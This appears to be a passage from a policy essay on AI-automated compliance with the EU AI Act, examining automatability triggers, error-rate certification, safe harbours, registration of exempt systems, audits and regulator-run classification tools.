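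### How far compliance costs might fall

In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025), a Georgetown University law professor, expects AI to bring compliance costs so close to zero that lawmakers should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. He counts only the work of complying, such as interpreting the rules, assessing risks and writing reports, and excludes the cost of the changes a rule requires. If a city banned facial recognition, the police department's paperwork would count as compliance burden, but the cost of dismantling its system would not.

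He argues that compliance is mostly legal work, and fairly simple, so models should automate it sooner than other legal work. His main example is the AI Act. A model can process the whole text at once, and many of the Act's duties involve documents that models can draft or summarise.

Ohm also cites a copyright case from Hamburg. Under German law, owners who did not want their images collected for data mining had to object in a "machine readable" form. The court accepted ordinary website terms written for people, because current models can read them. If other courts follow that reasoning, firms could be legally expected to notice more because capable models exist.

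The claim that compliance work is simple is truer of drafting technical documentation than of classification. Ohm expects ambiguous rules to be hard to automate, and the exemptions in Article 6(3) contain many ambiguous terms. He tells sceptics that if models prove too error-prone for compliance work, the case for regulating AI gets stronger. But a model could write a convincing file cheaply and still get the category wrong one time in ten. The firm's costs would then fall as Ohm predicts, and the errors might go unnoticed.

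O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect larger costs to remain. Some duties, such as guarding a data centre, need a physical presence, and some need human testers. Others take time that software cannot shorten, such as a compulsory six-month wait before a release. They cite an estimate that regulation-related tasks make up 1.34% of the average US firm's labour costs, which limits what that firm could save on staff.

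This disagreement matters less for self-classification, because on either view it is desk work that a model can do cheaply. Neither paper measures how accurately models do this work, but O'Keefe and Frazier propose a law that would make accuracy a condition.

### A law that waits for a tool

Cheap compliance helps a firm only if the tools arrive before the duties do. O’Keefe and Frazier therefore propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a law until AI can largely automate compliance with it. They illustrate it with an imaginary US bill on exporting AI models that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The bill would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated system exists which:

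- can determine whether the bill covers a given model
- has a false positive rate and a false negative rate of at most 1% each
- is available to all affected firms on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per evaluation
- produces a summary that a person can easily review

The numbers are placeholders for a legislature to change. Applied to 10,000 systems of which the law covers 1,000, they give:

missed systems = 1,000 × 0.01 = 10

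wrongly flagged systems = 9,000 × 0.01 = 90

This tool would make a tenth as many errors as the 90% accurate tool in the earlier example, and about 92% of its "covered" verdicts would be correct (990 of 1,080). If the law covered only 100 of the 10,000 systems, the same tool would miss one and wrongly flag 99, so half of its "covered" verdicts would be wrong. A legislature that cares about the burden on firms would need to set the false positive rate based on how many systems it expects the law to cover.

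The 1% error rate also applies only to a single, honest query. If firms ask up to three times and keep the first "not covered" answer, the tool misses about 30 systems instead of 10, assuming its errors are independent.

The price cap would not transfer easily to other laws either. The imaginary bill covers only models that cost more than $10 million to train, so a $10,000 evaluation adds at most 0.1% to that cost. For a start-up selling recruitment software, $10,000 could be more than a lawyer would charge for the same answer.

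### Who would write the answer key

Before the Secretary can find that a tool errs at most 1% of the time, someone has to establish the right answers. For the pathogen bill, an expensive experiment could in principle measure how much a model helps an untrained person, but no experiment can determine whether a recruitment tool performs a "preparatory task".

An answer key written by lawyers records their opinions, and the annotators in AIReg-Bench agreed only moderately. Suppose a tool must have a false negative rate of 1% or less to pass, but 3% of the systems the key lists as covered are really exempt. A perfect tool would contradict the key on those systems, score a false negative rate of 3% and fail, while a tool that had learned the key's mistakes would pass. A test can certify a 1% error rate only if the key's own error rate is well below 1%.

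Officials could avoid the problem by testing only on cases where experts agree, but they would then learn little about how the tool performs on the rest. appliedAI could not clearly classify 40% of the 106 systems it reviewed under the draft Act. If a tool were wrong on 1% of the clear cases and 25% of the unclear ones, it would pass a test limited to clear cases despite an overall error rate of almost 11% (0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 25%).

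To be 95% confident that a tool misses less than 1% of covered systems, an authority would also need to test it on about 300 covered systems with reliable labels, and the tool would have to get every one right. A tool that misses 1% has a 0.99ⁿ chance of missing none of n such systems, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. The benchmark by Davvetas and colleagues has only 86 covered systems.

For the AI Act, the European Commission is the obvious body to write the test. An authority re-examining a provider's classification applies the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines, according to Blue Note Logic's *Procedure for dealing with AI systems classified by the provider as non-high-risk*. The Commission could build a catalogue of decided cases, as customs authorities do, and keep some secret so that vendors cannot train their tools on them. But every approved tool would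 then reproduce the Commission's reading of the Act, including any part that the Court of Justice later rejects.

### The risk of regulating too late

O'Keefe and Frazier concede that a trigger could delay a law for too long if dangerous AI arrives before the tool that makes compliance cheap. They leave policymakers to decide whether they fear regulating too soon more than regulating too late. Software that ranks job applicants is already on sale, so a hiring law that waited for a 1% error rate would leave applicants unprotected in the meantime.

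O'Keefe and Frazier argue that the trigger would encourage developers to build the tool by creating a market for it. That incentive may be weak, since nobody has to buy the tool until the law starts, and some of the firms best able to build it would gain from the delay. They suggest ways to speed up development, including subsidised computing power and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product once it exists. A legislature could also set a date by which the law would start even if the tool isn't ready.

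The EU recently considered a milder version of this idea. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), its first draft of the Digital Omnibus on AI, would have linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards or other support tools. The German AI Association welcomed this kind of conditional start in its position paper, KIBV (2026). The final regulation sets fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan for. An automatability trigger would probably be harder to run than the mechanism the EU abandoned, because checking that a standard has been published is far simpler than proving an error rate.

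### Protection for firms that use an approved tool

If an authority can identify a reliable tool, it can also reward firms for using it. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest a safe harbour, which legally protects anyone who meets set conditions. In the weakest version, a firm that properly uses an approved tool would get fewer or less intrusive inspections. A stronger version would presume that the firm had complied unless the authority proved otherwise. In the strongest version, using the tool would be conclusive evidence of reasonable care and would block negligence suits.

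A firm would lose the protection if it gave the approved tool incomplete or misleading information, or knowingly manipulated it into a favourable verdict. The seller of the applicant-ranking tool would therefore have no protection if it said only that its product "organises applications". As worded, the exclusion for incomplete information does not depend on intent, so a careless omission would also forfeit the protection, which gives firms a reason to upload the sales brochure as well.

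It is less clear what happens to a firm that describes its product accurately three times, gets one favourable answer, and files only that one. The firm has misled nobody, and it is debatable whether it has manipulated the tool. O'Keefe and Frazier give their exclusions only as examples, so a legislature could add a rule that the first complete submission counts, or require the firm to file every answer it received.

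The lightest version would reduce inspections for exactly the firms that rely on the tool, and inspections are one of the few ways to discover a false negative. If the tool misreads condition (d), every seller of ranking software that uses it could be wrong and still protected. Under the proposal, regulators should be confident that approved tools work in real use, and should approve tools only when several vendors offer one. The requirement for several vendors is meant to keep prices down. It would also reduce the number of firms exposed to any one vendor's mistake, although different models often make the same mistakes.

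The European Commission's *Article 80* page shows that European providers already have a chance to correct an honest mistake before facing a fine, so a safe harbour would help them less than it would help American providers.

### The dispute over registering exempt systems

A safe harbour depends on someone being able to question the classification later, and under the AI Act an authority would often start with the public database. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that providers should no longer have to register systems they consider exempt under Article 6(3). It wanted to reduce the burden on providers whose systems perform only narrow or procedural tasks. Providers would still have had to document their assessment.

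KIBV had campaigned for the change. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* called the duty "a disproportionate administrative burden" because exempt systems pose no significant risk. That is true of systems that qualify for the exemption, but the register exists so that an authority can check whether they do.

Sixty civil society organisations, public authorities and individuals signed a letter against the proposal. According to EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026), they warned that it could turn the Act into a form of self-regulation, and pointed out that the Commission estimated the saving at only about €100 per company. If 10,000 companies were affected, the total would be €1 million, while the Commission expected the whole package to save between €297 million and €433 million. The EDPB and EDPS supported simplification in general, despite their objection.

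Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) says the proposal "did not survive the negotiations". Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 kept the duty and deleted two items from the form. The table combines the European Union's list of deletions with the wording in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text.

| What a provider of an exempt system enters | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|
| Names and contact details | Kept |
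| Trade name of the system | Kept |
| Intended purpose | Kept |
| Condition in Article 6(3) that it relies on | Kept |
| Short summary of the reasons for the exemption | Deleted |
| Whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled | Kept |
| Member States where it is available | Deleted |

An authority can still use the remaining information to list every recruitment product that claims condition (d), compare each stated purpose with the provider's website, and ask for the full assessment where the two differ. A sudden cluster of similar entries might also reveal that many providers had used the same faulty tool.

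The deletions make this slower. Without the summary, an inspector has to request the file to learn why a provider thinks its ranking tool is preparatory. Without the list of countries, a national authority cannot tell from the entry whether the product is sold in its country. If models can draft compliance documents as cheaply as Ohm expects, they could write the missing summary at almost no cost, which weakens the case for deleting it.

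### Random audits

The register contains only what providers choose to declare, so an authority that wants to know the error rate has to check a random sample of the systems firms have cleared. In the earlier example, the 90% accurate tool cleared 8,200 systems when firms asked it once, 100 of them wrongly. When firms asked up to three times, it cleared 9,262, 271 of them wrongly. A sample of 300 would contain about four errors in the first case and nine in the second.

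A sample of 300 gives only a rough estimate, since it could easily contain seven errors instead of four by chance. If each audit took two working days, the sample would occupy about three inspectors for a year. A large authority could provide that many staff. The European Commission estimated that its AI Office, which supervises some AI systems at EU level, needed 53 full-time posts for the new tasks in the 2025 proposal. Firms would have more reason to object, because more than 290 of the 300 audited would have classified their products correctly.

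Drawing the sample is harder than funding it. Systems that providers place outside Annex III do not appear in the register, so inspectors would have to find them in app stores, procurement records and trade directories. The legal basis is a little uncertain. Article 80, in the text published by activeMind.legal, lets authorities carry out "appropriate checks" using the database, but a formal re-examination requires sufficient reason to suspect misclassification. An authority could probably request documents for randomly chosen systems, then re-examine those whose documents looked wrong.

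The auditors also have to be able to recognise errors. New York's enforcement department missed most of the potential violations that the state's auditors found at the same companies, so a random sample examined by the department would have produced a misleadingly low error rate.

### Keeping prompts and outputs

An authority could require firms to keep every question they ask a model about a product's category, every answer, and the documents they upload. These records would show whether a firm had asked the same question repeatedly or asked leading questions, much as the prompt did in the humanities grants case. A finished assessment conceals this. The records would also show whether a firm had withheld information from an approved tool, so a safe harbour could hardly work without them.

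Storing the records costs almost nothing. The serious objection to keeping them is that they may contain trade secrets and frank discussions of legal weaknesses, and firms that expect an inspector to read them may stop asking awkward questions. Employees can also ask a question on a private account first and use the official one only once they know the answer. Having the vendor keep the log would prevent a firm from deleting entries, but employees could still use private accounts first.

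A narrower rule could require a firm to file only how many times it submitted the product, the verdict each time, and what changed in the description between submissions. An inspector could then ask for the full text if a verdict switched from "high-risk" to "exempt".

### Testing rule sensitivity before use

A vendor or an authority could also measure a tool's rule sensitivity, which is how often its verdicts change when the legal text changes. This measurement needs no answer key, so it avoids the expert disagreement that makes a 1% error rate so hard to certify.

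A tool can score high without being accurate. If it answered yes or no at random, it would change about half its verdicts whenever the rule changed, and would appear very sensitive to the rule. The tester therefore also has to reword the question without changing the law or facts, and check that the verdict stays the same. A low score doesn't always indicate a faulty tool, because the facts in the test cases may reveal the answer.

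A stricter test would use pairs of products. A tool that applies condition (a) correctly should exempt software that only flags duplicate applications, but deny the exemption if the software also ranks the applicants. Experts would agree much more easily on a few hundred such pairs than on a representative sample of real products. However, vendors could train their tools to pass, so the pairs would have to stay secret and change regularly. No published results seem to exist for the compliance tools that firms now buy, so nobody knows what pass mark would be reasonable.

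### A tool run by the regulator

An authority could run a tool itself instead of approving private ones. O'Keefe and Frazier imagine a firm's AI system querying the regulator's system and getting guidance almost immediately. They quote a proposal by Nay and Paredes for automated preclearance, in which a firm describes a planned activity and learns within minutes whether it is approved, raises concerns, or needs more information or a human decision.

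The European Union's 2026 amendment takes a small step in this direction. It requires the AI Office to develop a questionnaire, including through an automated tool, for organisations that must assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights. Organisations would use it after a system has been classified, so it does not determine the system's category.

An official classification tool could record repeated questions and would apply one published reading of the law. It would also receive descriptions of products that providers later place outside Annex III and that never appear in the register. But O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that human regulators should not normally read what firms submit, so that firms can ask without fear. An authority that accepted this restriction would give up much of the information that makes the tool useful for enforcement. It could perhaps keep the submissions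 sealed and publish only totals, such as how many recruitment products the tool had cleared under each condition.

Mistakes by an official tool would be more awkward than mistakes by a private one. If the official tool wrongly cleared software that ranks job applicants, every provider that had described its product truthfully could cite the authority's own verdict to an inspector. The authority would have to decide in advance whether the tool's answers bind it. If they do, wrong answers would protect firms at the expense of job applicants. If they don't, firms would have little reason to choose the official tool over a more lenient private one.
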